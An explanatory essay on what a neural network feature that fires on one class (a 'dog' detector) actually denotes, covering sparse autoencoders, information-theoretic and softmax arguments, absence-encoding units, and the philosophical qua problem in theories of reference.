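# What a Neural Feature Denotes When It Detects One Class Among Several

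## Neural features and the rival readings of one detector

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "dog", through several layers of arithmetic. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations, and the next layer computes new numbers from them. Training adjusts the network's weights until the outputs are correct. Because nobody writes the intermediate steps by hand, people have to work out afterwards what the layers in between register. This work is called mechanistic interpretability, and its researchers often report that part of a network becomes active for one class of input and stays inactive for the others.

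A part of a network that is active only for dogs in a test may stand for dogs, for a visual cue that dogs share, or for the absence of everything else in the test. It is therefore hard to tell from this pattern what the part *denotes*, meaning which thing, kind or property it stands for. Philosophers faced the same puzzle before neural networks existed, when they asked what makes a thought or a brain state about one thing and not another.

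### What a feature is and when it fires

The simplest candidate for a meaningful part is a neuron, which is one of the numbers in a layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an easy case, a neuron in a language model whose activation is large whenever the current word is "blue" and near zero otherwise. When a researcher changes the neuron's value, the output shifts towards or away from blue things. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one kind of thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions one in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network encodes more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons, though Barez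 and colleagues caution that polysemantic neurons can also arise in other ways.

A combination of neurons can be represented as a direction. If a layer has *d* neurons, its activations on an input *x* form a vector *h(x)* with *d* entries, and a direction is a vector *φ* of length one in the same space. The dot product *φ · h(x)* measures how far *h(x)* extends in that direction. A single neuron is the case in which *φ* has only one non-zero entry.

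A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding directions worth looking at. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first, which they leave as it is. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard version. An encoder multiplies *h(x)* by a matrix of weights, adds a constant and replaces every negative result with zero. This gives a list of feature activations *f₁(x), f₂(x), …*, usually much longer than the list of neurons. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations as a weighted sum of directions:

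*h(x) ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …*

Training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature activations. The penalty drives most activations to zero, so a few features have to account for each input. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion samples of its activations, and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. The training objective has no term for dogs or any other property of the world, so people have to interpret what each feature stands for after training.

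A feature *fires* on an input when its activation exceeds some threshold. For a neuron or a direction, the researcher has to choose the threshold. For an SAE feature, zero is the natural choice because most activations are exactly zero. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used top-*k* SAEs, which keep the *k* largest activations on each input and set the rest to zero. In the later layers of one classifier, *k* was 384, out of 2,048 features. A photograph with nothing familiar in it therefore still leaves 384 features active, and a feature can have a zero activation on a picture merely because 384 others had larger ones. The researchers asked a vision-language model to describe the features and told it that a non-zero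 activation means the feature "found what it is looking for", which is more than a non-zero activation shows in these SAEs.

### The feature and what it stands for

The word "feature" causes trouble because researchers use it both for an internal part of a network and for whatever that part responds to. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and nodes of circuits among the word's meanings, all of them internal units on which a researcher can intervene. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a feature is a unit of an SAE. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) instead uses the word for a pattern in the input, and calls the direction that encodes it a "feature vector". Some works use the word in both senses. The post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, by a philosopher of cognitive science, collects examples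 from two founding papers of the field, in which Olah and colleagues write of features connected by weights, which must be inside the network, but also of "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of the dog.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, explain the philosophical distinction between a *vehicle*, the internal item that does the representing, and its *content*, the external condition that the vehicle represents. On a map, the ink lines are the vehicle and the coastline is the content. If "feature" names only the vehicle, and "property" names a characteristic of inputs or of things in the world, we can ask separately which parts of the network carry content and what content they carry. Barez and colleagues' definition combines these questions, since they count a structure in activation space as a feature only if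 its activation predicts, and matters causally to, the presence or expression of some concept. That standard is reasonable for a finished explanation, but less convenient when the pairing of feature and concept is itself in dispute.

Vehicles and contents also don't have to match one to one. The cat-and-car neuron seems to carry two contents. Conversely, Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests need not be the only place where the model encodes refusal.

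The content of a feature determines what would make its firing correct. The *extension* of a content is the set of all things it applies to, so the extension of the content *cat* is the set of all cats. Two properties are *coextensive* in a population when they apply to exactly the same members of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the stock example of having a heart and having a kidney, which are different properties but, on the usual assumption, belong to the same creatures. Properties can also be coextensive by local accident. In a collection of photographs without wolves, foxes or jackals, "dog" and "member of the dog family" pick out the same pictures.

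*Misrepresentation* occurs when a feature fires although its content does not apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. The paper set off the person's representation of a cat, but paper is not in that representation's extension, so the person made a mistake. Many philosophers hold that nothing can represent unless it can also misrepresent.

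For neural features, though, apparent mistakes are ambiguous. Karmacharya and colleagues took the most active features on 200 ordinary ImageNet pictures and on pictures that differed from the training data, and had a model judge whether each feature's label applied to the picture. Labels fitted the unusual pictures less often. The features may have misfired, or the labels may have been wrong from the start without this showing on the ordinary pictures. The top-*k* rule could also explain the result, because it makes some features fire on any picture. The rate of agreement alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

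### A dog detector and its rivals

Suppose an image classifier contains a feature that fires on every picture of a dog in a test and on no picture of a cat or a bird. This case is only slightly tidier than real ones. One of the sample labels in Karmacharya and colleagues is "white and brown dogs", and *SALVE* (2025) reports an SAE feature that dominates for the class of English springer spaniels. In *SALVE*, a heat map of the image regions behind the activation highlights the spaniel and not the background. The map is useful evidence about where the relevant pixels are, but it does not settle the feature's content, because the region that holds a springer also holds a dog, a mammal and a stretch of wavy coat.

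The choice among such readings determines which firings are errors. Firing on a wolf is a mistake if the feature's content is *dog* but correct if the content is *member of the dog family*. The choice also determines what a monitor built on the feature would miss. An alarm installed to detect dogs that in fact depends on the look of a snout will not go off when a dog faces away from the camera.

#### A broader or narrower kind

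Every dog belongs to many kinds at once, which underlies what philosophers call the qua problem. The feature might stand for mammals, or for terriers. If its content is *mammal*, it misses every cat, and if its content is *terrier*, every firing on a poodle is a false alarm. These errors count against the two readings without strictly refuting them, because a feature that can misrepresent at all might do so often. The reading *member of the dog family* implies no such errors as long as the test contains no wolves or foxes.

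Features seem to occur at different levels of generality. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the image encoder DINOv2. They used WordNet, a lexical database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy (Pembroke corgi under corgi, corgi under dog), to find the smallest group containing all the ImageNet classes on which each feature fires. They then calculated what share of the ImageNet classes in that group the feature fires on. In layer 36, they found 90 features that fire on every ImageNet class in a group of several, such as whales, warships, or sharks and rays.

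This is good evidence that such features do not respond to one species or one type of ship alone. But the method arrives at "whale" by choosing the smallest group that contains every class the feature fires on, and it counts every firing as meaningful. A single stray firing on a class outside that group would change the answer to a larger group. A feature that fires on only one class automatically gets a perfect score, whatever it stands for.

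#### A coextensive cue

Dog snouts have a recognisable texture in close-up photographs. If every dog in the test shows its snout, and no cat or bird has anything similar, then "dog" and "has this snout texture" apply to the same test images, and the feature's record is flawless whether we read it as detecting dogs or the texture. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* raises a cruder version of the worry, that a vision model may represent only fluffy-looking things rather than dogs.

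The title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* gives an example from language. "Coffee" and "coffins" begin with the same four letters, so a feature that responded to spelling would fire on both words, and would look like a coffee feature until somebody tested it on "coffins". Spelling is only one possible explanation of the firing, but it shows how a feature that detects a cue can appear, in a narrow test, to detect the thing itself.

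#### A disjunction

The feature might also fire on a distant fox. We could call this an error by a dog feature, or we could say that the feature's content was *dog or distant fox* all along, so there was no error. The second description looks like a trick because any mistake could be explained away like this.

Sometimes, however, a disjunction is the natural description, as with the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. Bricken and colleagues give a small calculation that shows how training can favour one. Take a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive kinds of input, A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different prediction. If the neuron fires on A alone, the model can be certain about A but must split its probability among three options the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on A or B, the model always has two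 options left, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favours the disjunctive neuron. This result applies to networks that learn by predicting. An SAE learns by minimising reconstruction error, which does not create the same incentive, so an SAE feature for "dog or distant fox" would need some other explanation.

#### Another stage of the causal chain

A series of causes connects the dog to the feature: light from the dog's coat, a camera sensor, a grid of pixels, and the activations of earlier layers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* raises the question of why a representation in human perception should mean *dog* and not *retinal projection of a dog*, given that both are among its causes. For a classifier, the rival content is a pattern in the image. This differs from the snout reading because a pattern of pixels, unlike a snout,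 can exist without an animal.

One test collection in Olson and colleagues consists of paintings, cartoons and sculptures of ImageNet classes. Firing on a cartoon dog is an error if the feature stands for the animal, but correct if it stands for a dog-like image. The image reading is attractive because the classifier receives only pixels, but that doesn't prove it, since people see dogs only through their retinas and still think about dogs.

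#### The complement

On the *complement reading*, the feature stands for "neither cat nor bird". Where every picture shows a dog, a cat or a bird, this content has the same extension as *dog*. A feature with this content is easy to build. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) prove by construction that a network can contain neurons that encode an absence. Such a neuron needs positive input to keep it active and a negative connection from a part of the network that detects the thing whose absence it encodes.

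The dog detector in the running example could be wired in two ways. In one, the feature adds up evidence from snouts, ears and paws. In the other, it is active by default, and the network's cat and bird detectors switch it off. Both versions fire on all the dogs and none of the cats or birds. A photograph of a teapot would distinguish them, because only the second would fire on it.

An output of zero does not by itself show which wiring is present. Hesse and colleagues note that a neuron that replaces negative values with zero gives the same output whether an input pushed it far below zero or had no effect on it. They therefore count a neuron as encoding a concept's absence only if adding that concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation, and they suggest looking at the value before negatives are replaced with zero.

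Even if that test gives a positive result, the feature's content may be mixed. In their example of a classifier for Irish setters, evidence for the class comes partly from the setter's own snout and feet and partly from the absence of other breeds' snouts. A dog feature that worked the same way would respond to dog parts and lose activation when a cat was added to the image, so *neither cat nor bird* would describe only part of what drives it.

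## What telling one class from the rest does and does not settle

A feature that fires on dogs and on no other class divides a collection of pictures into those on which it fires and those on which it does not. Information theory can measure this division exactly. But if the collection has a fixed list of classes and one class per picture, "dog" and "none of the other classes" describe the same pictures, so they get the same score on any measure that depends only on the division.

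### What firing and silence convey

Suppose the collection has ten equally common classes and the feature never makes an error. A signal with probability *p* conveys log₂(1/*p*) bits, where one bit is what someone learns from a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely. The feature fires on one picture in ten, so:

- firing conveys log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits
- silence conveys log₂ (10/9), or about 0.15 bits
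- the average is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.47 bits

When the dog feature fires, an observer knows the picture's class. On most pictures it doesn't fire, and the observer can only rule out dogs, which raises the probability of each remaining class from 10% to about 11%. By comparison, a feature that fired on five of the ten classes would convey exactly one bit whether it fired or not.

The 3.32 bits reflect how rare dog pictures are, which doesn't settle whether the feature is about dogs, because "none of the other nine classes" is exactly as rare as "dog". Firing also conveys more general facts. As Ryder (2009) explains in *Problems of representation II*, a signal that carries the information that a tuba is present also carries the information that a brass instrument is present. If four of the ten classes are mammals, learning that a picture shows a mammal provides log₂(10/4), about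 1.32 bits.

Ryder describes one remedy, from the philosopher Fred Dretske, that restricts a state's content to the most specific information it carries. This favours "dog" over "mammal", but not over "none of the other nine", which is just as specific in this collection.

### The same feature in another population

Real detectors make errors. Suppose the feature fires on 95% of dogs and on 2% of other pictures. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a picture on which it fires shows a dog:

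*P(dog | fires) = 0.95 P(dog) / [0.95 P(dog) + 0.02 P(not dog)]*

If one picture in ten shows a dog, then 100 of 1,000 pictures show dogs. The feature fires on 95 of them and on 18 of the other 900, so 95 of its 113 firings, or 84%, are on dogs. If only one picture in a thousand shows a dog, then 100 of 100,000 pictures show dogs. The feature again fires on 95 of them, but also on 1,998 of the others, so only about 4.5% of its firings are on dogs.

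If a feature represented whatever its firing makes probable, this feature would represent dogs in the first collection and something that is not a dog in the second. That is hard to accept, because nothing inside the network differs between the two cases.

The ratio of the two rates, 0.95 to 0.02, is a more stable measure. In both collections, firing multiplies the odds that a picture shows a dog by 47.5. But this ratio still depends somewhat on the population, because the 2% is an average over all the other pictures. If wolves cause most of the false alarms, a collection with more wolves will have a higher false-alarm rate. As long as every picture belongs to one of the listed classes, the ratio for "none of the other classes" is also 47.5.

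### Weights that only compare classes

In the last layer of a standard classifier, pushing the output towards "dog" is the same as pushing it away from the other answers, so a researcher can't determine which of the two the feature does by looking inside the network there.

That layer has a vector of weights *wₖ* for each class *k*. Leaving aside the constant that usually goes with it, the score of class *k* is the dot product *wₖ · h*, where *h* is the list of activations from the layer before. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

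*pₖ = exp(wₖ · h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h)*

Now add the same vector *c* to the weights of every class. Each score goes up by *c · h*, so each exponential is multiplied by exp(*c · h*):

*exp((wₖ + c) · h) / Σⱼ exp((wⱼ + c) · h) = exp(c · h) exp(wₖ · h) / [exp(c · h) Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h)] = pₖ*

The common factor cancels, so every probability stays the same. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) includes a short proof of the converse, that two lists of scores give the same probabilities only if they differ by a constant. The probabilities therefore determine only the differences between the scores.

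Take a classifier for dogs, cats and birds, and a feature *f* that is either 0 or 1. If only *f* affects the scores, all three sets of weights below give the same classifier.

| Weights on *f* for dog, cat, bird | Probability of dog when *f* = 1 | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 79% | 2 | 4 |
| 0, −2, −2 | 79% | 4 | 8 |
| 4/3, −2/3, −2/3 | 79% | 2.67 | 2.67 |

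The feature looks like evidence for dogs if its weights for dog, cat and bird are 2, 0 and 0, and like evidence against cats and birds if they are 0, −2 and −2. A researcher could even subtract the "dog" weights from every class's weights, which would set all the "dog" weights to zero, and the classifier would recognise dogs as well as it did before.

The probabilities do rule out some readings. A feature that counts only against cats has the weights 0, −2, 0, which are equivalent to 2, 0, 2. Such a feature raises the score of birds as much as that of dogs, so it differs from a dog feature. With only two classes, even this distinction disappears. The University of Edinburgh's *Softmax regression*, a set of lecture notes, derives the formula for this case:

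*p_A = 1 / [1 + exp(−(w_A − w_B) · h)]*

The prediction depends only on the vector *w_A − w_B*. Moving the activations along this vector raises the probability of A and lowers the probability of B by the same amount, so "detects A" and "detects the absence of B" describe the same direction.

Hesse and colleagues found something similar in a small network they trained to tell whether an image contains a green pixel. The weights leading to the two outputs were roughly mirror images. As a result, red pixels lowered the score for "green pixel present", even though they were irrelevant to the correct answer.

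Ordinary training does little to determine the part of the weights common to all classes. According to the Edinburgh notes, a training example changes *wₖ* in proportion to *(yₖ − pₖ)h*, where *yₖ* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The *yₖ* add up to one and so do the *pₖ*, so the changes add up to zero across the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of the class weights at its random starting value.

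A penalty on large weights can single out one set of weights. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *Regularization Paths for GLMs via Coordinate Descent*, show that a penalty on squared weights centres each feature's weights on their mean, while a penalty on absolute weights centres them on a median. In the example above, the squared penalty gives (4/3, −2/3, −2/3) and the absolute penalty gives (2, 0, 0). Whether the feature looks like pure evidence for dogs therefore depends on the choice of penalty, which has no effect on these predictions. With two classes, the absolute penalty doesn't single out one set of weights, because the absolute values in (2, 0), (0, −2) and (1, −1) all have the same total.

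### What might break the tie

#### Rectified activations

The sign of a feature can also be arbitrary. Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that if two networks always give the same scores, then under some standard conditions an invertible linear map relates the activations before their last layers. One such map multiplies every activation by −1, and the scores stay the same if the last layer's weights are also multiplied by −1. The activation along a direction can therefore be high for dogs in one network and low for dogs in another that gives the same scores.

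Many networks prevent this simple reversal by applying a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. But ReLU doesn't prevent a network from detecting an absence. Let *f* be 1 on dogs and 0 on everything else, and let a later unit compute:

*g = ReLU(1 − f)*

This unit is 0 on dogs and 1 on the other nine classes. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) describes the same construction, in which a network subtracts an activation from a large positive constant.

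The two units divide the pictures into the same two groups, but *g* conveys 0.15 bits when it fires and 3.32 when it is silent, the reverse of *f*. The average is still 0.47 bits. "Not a dog" seems a better label for *g* than "one of the other nine classes", because *g* would also fire on a blank picture that left *f* at zero.

*f* and *g* differ once *f* can take values above 1. If *f* is 1.5 for a distant dog and 3 for a close one, *g* is zero for both, so only the dog feature keeps information about how strong the evidence is.

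A third unit could compute ReLU(1 − *g*), which is again 1 on dogs and 0 on everything else. Its only incoming connection is negative and comes from a unit that detects the absence of dogs, yet adding a dog to a picture makes it fire. By Hesse and colleagues' test, which measures the effect of adding something to the input, this unit encodes the presence of dogs. A researcher who looked only at the sign of the last connection would wrongly conclude that it encodes their absence.

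#### Sparsity

An SAE has a reason to prefer *f* to *g*. Suppose *f* contributes the direction *d* to the reconstruction, on top of a constant *b*. Because *f = 1 − g*, the SAE could get the same reconstruction from *g*, with a different constant and the opposite direction:

*b + f d = (b + d) + g(−d)*

*f* and *g* produce identical errors, but the sparsity penalty favours whichever fires on fewer pictures. With ten equally common classes, the average activation of *f* is 0.1 and that of *g* is 0.9, so the penalty is nine times as large for *g*. If nine pictures in ten showed dogs, the penalty would be smaller for *g*, and if half did, it would be the same for both.

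An SAE may need two features to represent a single variable if that variable is rarely zero. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives the best SAE for data that vary along one dimension, when activations cannot be negative. This SAE has one feature if the variable is sparse, and two features with opposite directions if it is dense. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes an SAE that allows negative activations, so one feature can represent a contrast such as positive and negative sentiment. The number of features a researcher finds for a contrast therefore depends partly on the SAE's design.

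Dogs and non-dogs are less alike than the two ends of a contrast such as male and female. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, point out that many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite. They represent such a concept by a vector with a definite length as well as a direction, and predict that all animal words have the same value along it. This is a reason to treat "animal" as the more basic side, though the value depends on the choice of origin, because adding the same vector to every output word's vector changes the value without changing the probabilities.

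None of this settles whether to describe *f* as "dog" or "none of the other nine". Sparsity explains why the feature fires on the rare cell, but both descriptions pick out that cell, and the sparsity penalty is the same under either.

#### What a consumer does

How later parts of the network use the activation may be a better guide to what the feature denotes, and some theories of content treat this use as decisive. For example, a feature might fire when the network's cat and bird detectors are both silent. In one system, its firing leads to the caption "dog". In another, it sends the picture to a person for review, because the system has detected no animal it can identify. The feature responds identically to pictures of dogs, cats and birds in both systems, but "dog" better explains its use in the first, and "neither cat nor bird" better explains its use in the second.

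A softmax layer that can answer only "dog", "cat" or "bird" is a much less useful guide to what a feature denotes, because evidence for dogs changes its probabilities in the same way as evidence against both cats and birds. A consumer's use of the feature can settle whether it denotes "dog" or "neither cat nor bird" only if the consumer can treat a dog differently from everything else that is neither a cat nor a bird.

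### Pictures outside the original classes

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines the "closed set assumption" as the assumption that the classes in the data are the only ones that exist. This assumption is implicit in a model trained on cats and dogs. A picture of a teapot breaks it, so the picture distinguishes "dog" from "neither cat nor bird". A picture of a dog and a cat together also distinguishes them, but the original collection had only one animal per picture.

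Let *d*, *c* and *b* be on-off detectors for dog parts, cats and birds. A network could combine them in at least three ways that all work perfectly on the original pictures.

| Wiring | Dog | Cat | Teapot | Dog and cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: ReLU(*d*) | fires | silent | silent | fires |
| Absence: ReLU(1 − *c* − *b*) | fires | silent | fires | silent |
| Mixed: ReLU(*d* − *c* − *b*) | fires | silent | silent | silent |

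The presence wiring fires exactly when "dog" is true, and the absence wiring fires exactly when "neither cat nor bird" is true. The mixed wiring needs both conditions. In a top-*k* SAE, silence on the dog and cat together could also come from the competition between features that Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) describe in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*

Many channels in trained classifiers seem to be activated by some image content and suppressed by other content. Hesse and colleagues took the 100 pictures that most activated each channel in the final layer of the classifier VGG-19 and pasted a small patch into a corner of each one. Random patches reduced the average activation from 2.98 to 2.68, while patches chosen because they activated the channel least reduced it to 0.94. The effect was statistically significant in all 512 channels of VGG-19 and in 2,036 of the 2,048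 channels of another classifier, ResNet-50.

The researchers selected the patches for low activation, so some suppression is unsurprising. The contents of the patches are more interesting, because channels that mattered for one class often lost activation when the picture contained parts of a closely related class, as with Border collies and Leonbergers. This observation rests on examples that the researchers partly picked by hand.

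They also tested an older method, by Mu and Andreas, which describes neurons with logical formulas that can include "not". Patches showing what a formula excluded reduced the activation barely more than random patches did, from 2.53 to 2.51 in VGG-19. A formula with "not" can fit a neuron's firing pattern even if the excluded thing does not suppress the neuron.

Pictures of unfamiliar classes are a better test of the pure absence wiring, which should stay active on them. Dietterich and Guyer examined a network trained on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. About ten features had activations above 1 on pictures of the six known classes, compared with only about six on pictures of the four unfamiliar classes. This suggests that most of the network's features depend on something familiar being present, though some of the remaining six could be detecting an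 absence, the background, or a cue that known and unfamiliar classes share.

In a second experiment, they blurred the main object in pictures of known classes. If a feature's activation fell, they counted it as a presence feature, and if it rose, as an absence feature. They then studied the unfamiliar picture whose highest class score was the lowest. Presence features with positive weights accounted for 6.23 points of that score's shortfall, and absence features with negative weights for 1.11. Across all 857 unfamiliar pictures, presence features with positive weights accounted for nearly all the variation. Blurring is a crude way to remove an object, since it leaves the outline in place, but the difference between the two kinds of feature is large.

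These findings concern features in general, so an individual dog feature could still be an exception. Unfamiliar pictures can also get high scores without any absence wiring. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) report in *COSTARR* that one ImageNet class averaged a score of 8.96 on its own pictures and 8.14 on the unfamiliar pictures that the network most confidently assigned to it. They argue that a class's weights are close to zero for many features, so unusual activations in those features barely affect its score. Such a score adds up familiar cues and depends little on whatever else is in the picture.

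The final probability is even less reliable as a sign of something familiar. If a teapot gets a score of 0.5 for "dog" and −3 for both "cat" and "bird", softmax gives "dog" a probability of 94%, mainly because the other two scores are lower. To find out how a feature responds to the teapot, a researcher has to record that feature's activation.

Suppose the dog feature fires on a picture with no dog, cat or bird in it. The firing is a mistake if the feature stands for dogs, but correct if it stands for the absence of cats and birds. It supports the second reading only if we assume that the feature is usually right about pictures like this one, and nothing in the feature's results on dogs, cats and birds supports that assumption.

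## The qua problem: which kind a sample is named as

The dog feature's responses to dogs, cats and birds don't settle what the feature stands for. Philosophers of language face a similar problem with words. Someone sees a few animals and introduces a name for their kind, and the name also applies to animals nobody has seen yet. A theory of reference has to explain how a few samples determine which other animals the name applies to.

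### How a word attaches to a kind

Until the 1970s most philosophers held a description theory, on which a word refers to whatever fits the description that competent speakers associate with it. For "tiger", the description might be "large striped cat". Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, summarise the arguments with which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam persuaded many philosophers to reject this theory. Most people can talk about Einstein without knowing a description that fits only him. Speakers could also discover that an optical illusion had fooled them, and that the animals they call tigers have three legs and no stripes. Kripke held that "tiger" would still refer to these animals, even though the description would be false of them.

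Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that its rivers contain a liquid called XYZ, which looks and behaves like water but is not H₂O. In the sixteenth century nobody could have told the two liquids apart. If the descriptions in people's heads determined reference, "water" would have referred to both liquids on both planets. Most philosophers of language judge that people on Earth referred only to H₂O, so something outside their heads must have helped determine what the word referred to.

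Kripke and Putnam's alternative is the causal theory of reference, which has two parts. In *grounding*, someone who perceives a sample introduces a term for things of that kind. In *borrowing*, other people pick up the term in conversation and pass it on, so a chain of speakers connects their uses to the sample. Putnam could not tell an elm from other trees, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he had ultimately borrowed it from biologists.

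Schloeder points out in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?* that naming a kind takes one more step than naming an individual. Parents can point at the baby they are naming, but someone naming gold can point only at some lumps, and the name has to extend from those lumps to all other gold. Causal theorists say it extends to everything with the same inner constitution as the samples, which for gold turned out to be atomic number 79.

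### One animal, several kinds

Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, in their textbook *Language and Reality*, showed that this account leaves open which kind a word refers to. Their example is the echidna, a spiny Australian anteater. Any sample echidna is also a monotreme (a mammal that lays eggs), a mammal and a vertebrate, and it shares an underlying nature with the other members of each group. If a new word refers to everything with the same nature as the sample, it could refer to echidnas alone, to echidnas and platypuses, to all mammals, or to all vertebrates. The *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as", is to explain what makes the word refer to the animal as an echidna.

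An answer to one part of this problem may leave other parts unsolved. Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, finds three questions in the paper of 1983 in which Sterelny introduced it:

- Does the namer name an individual or a property?
- If it is an individual, is it the whole animal, the animal without its hair, or a brief stretch of its life?
- If it is a property, which of the sample's many properties is it?

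The question about individuals arises for ordinary names too. Douglas (2018), in *The Qua-Problem and Meaning Scepticism*, retells Devitt's example of a cat, Nana, whom somebody might name while she peers around a corner. The namer sees part of the cat for a few seconds, but the name refers to the whole cat throughout her life. With kinds, the word might also attach to a visible property of the sample, so that "tiger" means the stripes. The snout reading of a dog feature is an example of this, while the mammal reading concerns the choice among kinds.

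Nobody in this debate seriously doubts that "echidna" refers to echidnas. But a person looking at an echidna could instead name the mammals, the spines, or that one animal, and people do name all these sorts of thing. Devitt and Sterelny argue that perceptual contact with the sample is the same in every case, so something else must differ.

### A description in the namer's mind

Devitt and Sterelny's answer brings back a little of the description theory. They suggest that the namer has to think of the sample, perhaps unconsciously, under a general term such as "animal" or "material object". Somebody who says "I name that animal species 'tiger'" excludes the stripes, the front half of the tiger and the individual tiger. The description "animal species" determines what sort of thing receives the name, and contact with the sample determines which of the many species it is. Philosophers call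 the theory hybrid because it relies on both description and contact.

The description has to exclude something, so "that thing" is too general. It also has to specify the right taxonomic level. Devitt and Porter note that biologists class echidnas as a family with three genera, so a namer who thought "animal species" in front of a single echidna would have named only that animal's species rather than all echidnas.

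The philosophers Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher gave a more detailed version in 2000, which Schloeder quotes. Their namer has samples, *foils* (things the term should not cover) and a list of descriptions. Every sample satisfies all the descriptions, and every foil fails at least one. The term refers to whatever has the inner constitution that helps to cause each of the described properties in the samples and that all the foils lack. A cow among the foils excludes the constitution that all mammals share, because the cow has it too. To exclude the constitution that all monotremes share, the namer needs a platypus among them. Like foils, the other classes in an image collection exclude only the broader kinds to which they belong.

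Hybrid theories also explain why some terms refer to nothing. Chemists introduced "phlogiston" to name a substance that burning materials release, but no substance fits that description.

Hybrid theories require namers to be right about something. Medieval scholars were badly wrong about the nature of magnets, but, as the philosopher Richard Miller argued, they could hardly have been wrong *about magnets* without referring to them. Kripke considered the possibility that cats are demons planted by a magician, and was inclined to say that cats would then have turned out not to be animals. But if the first people to use the word "cat" had to think of cats as an animal species, the naming would have failed and there would be no cats. Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*, considers this a serious objection to hybrid theories.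 It applies particularly to theories that require a specific description, since a namer who thought only "that kind of creature" would still have named the demons.

Reinikainen also raises a regress objection. A namer who thinks "animal species" must already have a term that refers to animal species, and if that term also needs a true description, the same question arises about the terms in that description. Yet children seem to learn "dog" before "animal". A hybrid theorist can answer that a child thinks of dogs as animals before learning the word, but nobody has explained how the child's thought comes to be about animals. Jutronić (2019), in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*, regards this as the deeper problem, because causal theorists set out to explain what words and thoughts are about without already assuming it.

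Descriptions can raise qua problems of their own. Douglas reports an argument by Martin Kusch, who imagines a sceptic suggesting that the name "Kripke" might refer to Kripke up to 2006 and to Putnam afterwards. If the namer replies that the name was for an individual, the sceptic asks why "individual" doesn't also cover such a combination of the two men. Douglas answers that a linguistic community accepts only some uses of "individual" and would reject this one. Jutronić objects that a community's habits explain how people borrow a term, while the qua problem concerns its first use.

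### Causes without descriptions

Miller proposed in 1992 that the right kind of causal link is enough to determine which kind a sample is named as. On Jutronić's account of his proposal, a speaker can use perceptual contact with a thing *x* to attach a name to the kind *Q* if *x*, qua *Q*, causes the speaker to acquire a reliable ability to discriminate *Q*s. Sterelny had already required such an ability in 1983, but Miller saw that the ability alone is not enough, because someone who can pick out kangaroos can thereby pick out hopping marsupials and a tourist attraction. He therefore added that the sample must produce the ability *because* it belongs to the kind.

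Miller explained the "because" with counterfactuals. If "kangaroo" refers to marsupials, then a marsupial that was not a kangaroo would have given the speaker the ability to recognise marsupials. That seems false, since a speaker who had met a koala would presumably have learned to recognise koalas. If the word refers to kangaroos, then a kangaroo that was not a marsupial would have given the speaker the ability to recognise kangaroos. Miller accepted this second counterfactual, but it is hard to assess, because there could hardly be such an animal. Jutronić argues that the counterfactuals don't settle the matter, since the animal in front of the namer is both a kangaroo and a marsupial, and the namer could acquire either ability. Jutronić also doubts that a namer needs to be able to recognise the kind at all.

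Deutsch (2021), in *Is There a "Qua Problem" for a Purely Causal Account of Reference*, goes further and calls the qua problem an illusion. If someone pours hot acid into a glass beaker and the beaker breaks, it may break because the liquid is hot, not because it is acidic. Causes produce their effects because of some of their properties and not others, and nobody finds this mysterious. Suppose Adam meets a large animal in a forest and says "I dub this an 'elephant'". According to Deutsch, the animal caused the dubbing because it was an elephant, not because it was loud or grey, so "elephant" refers to elephants.

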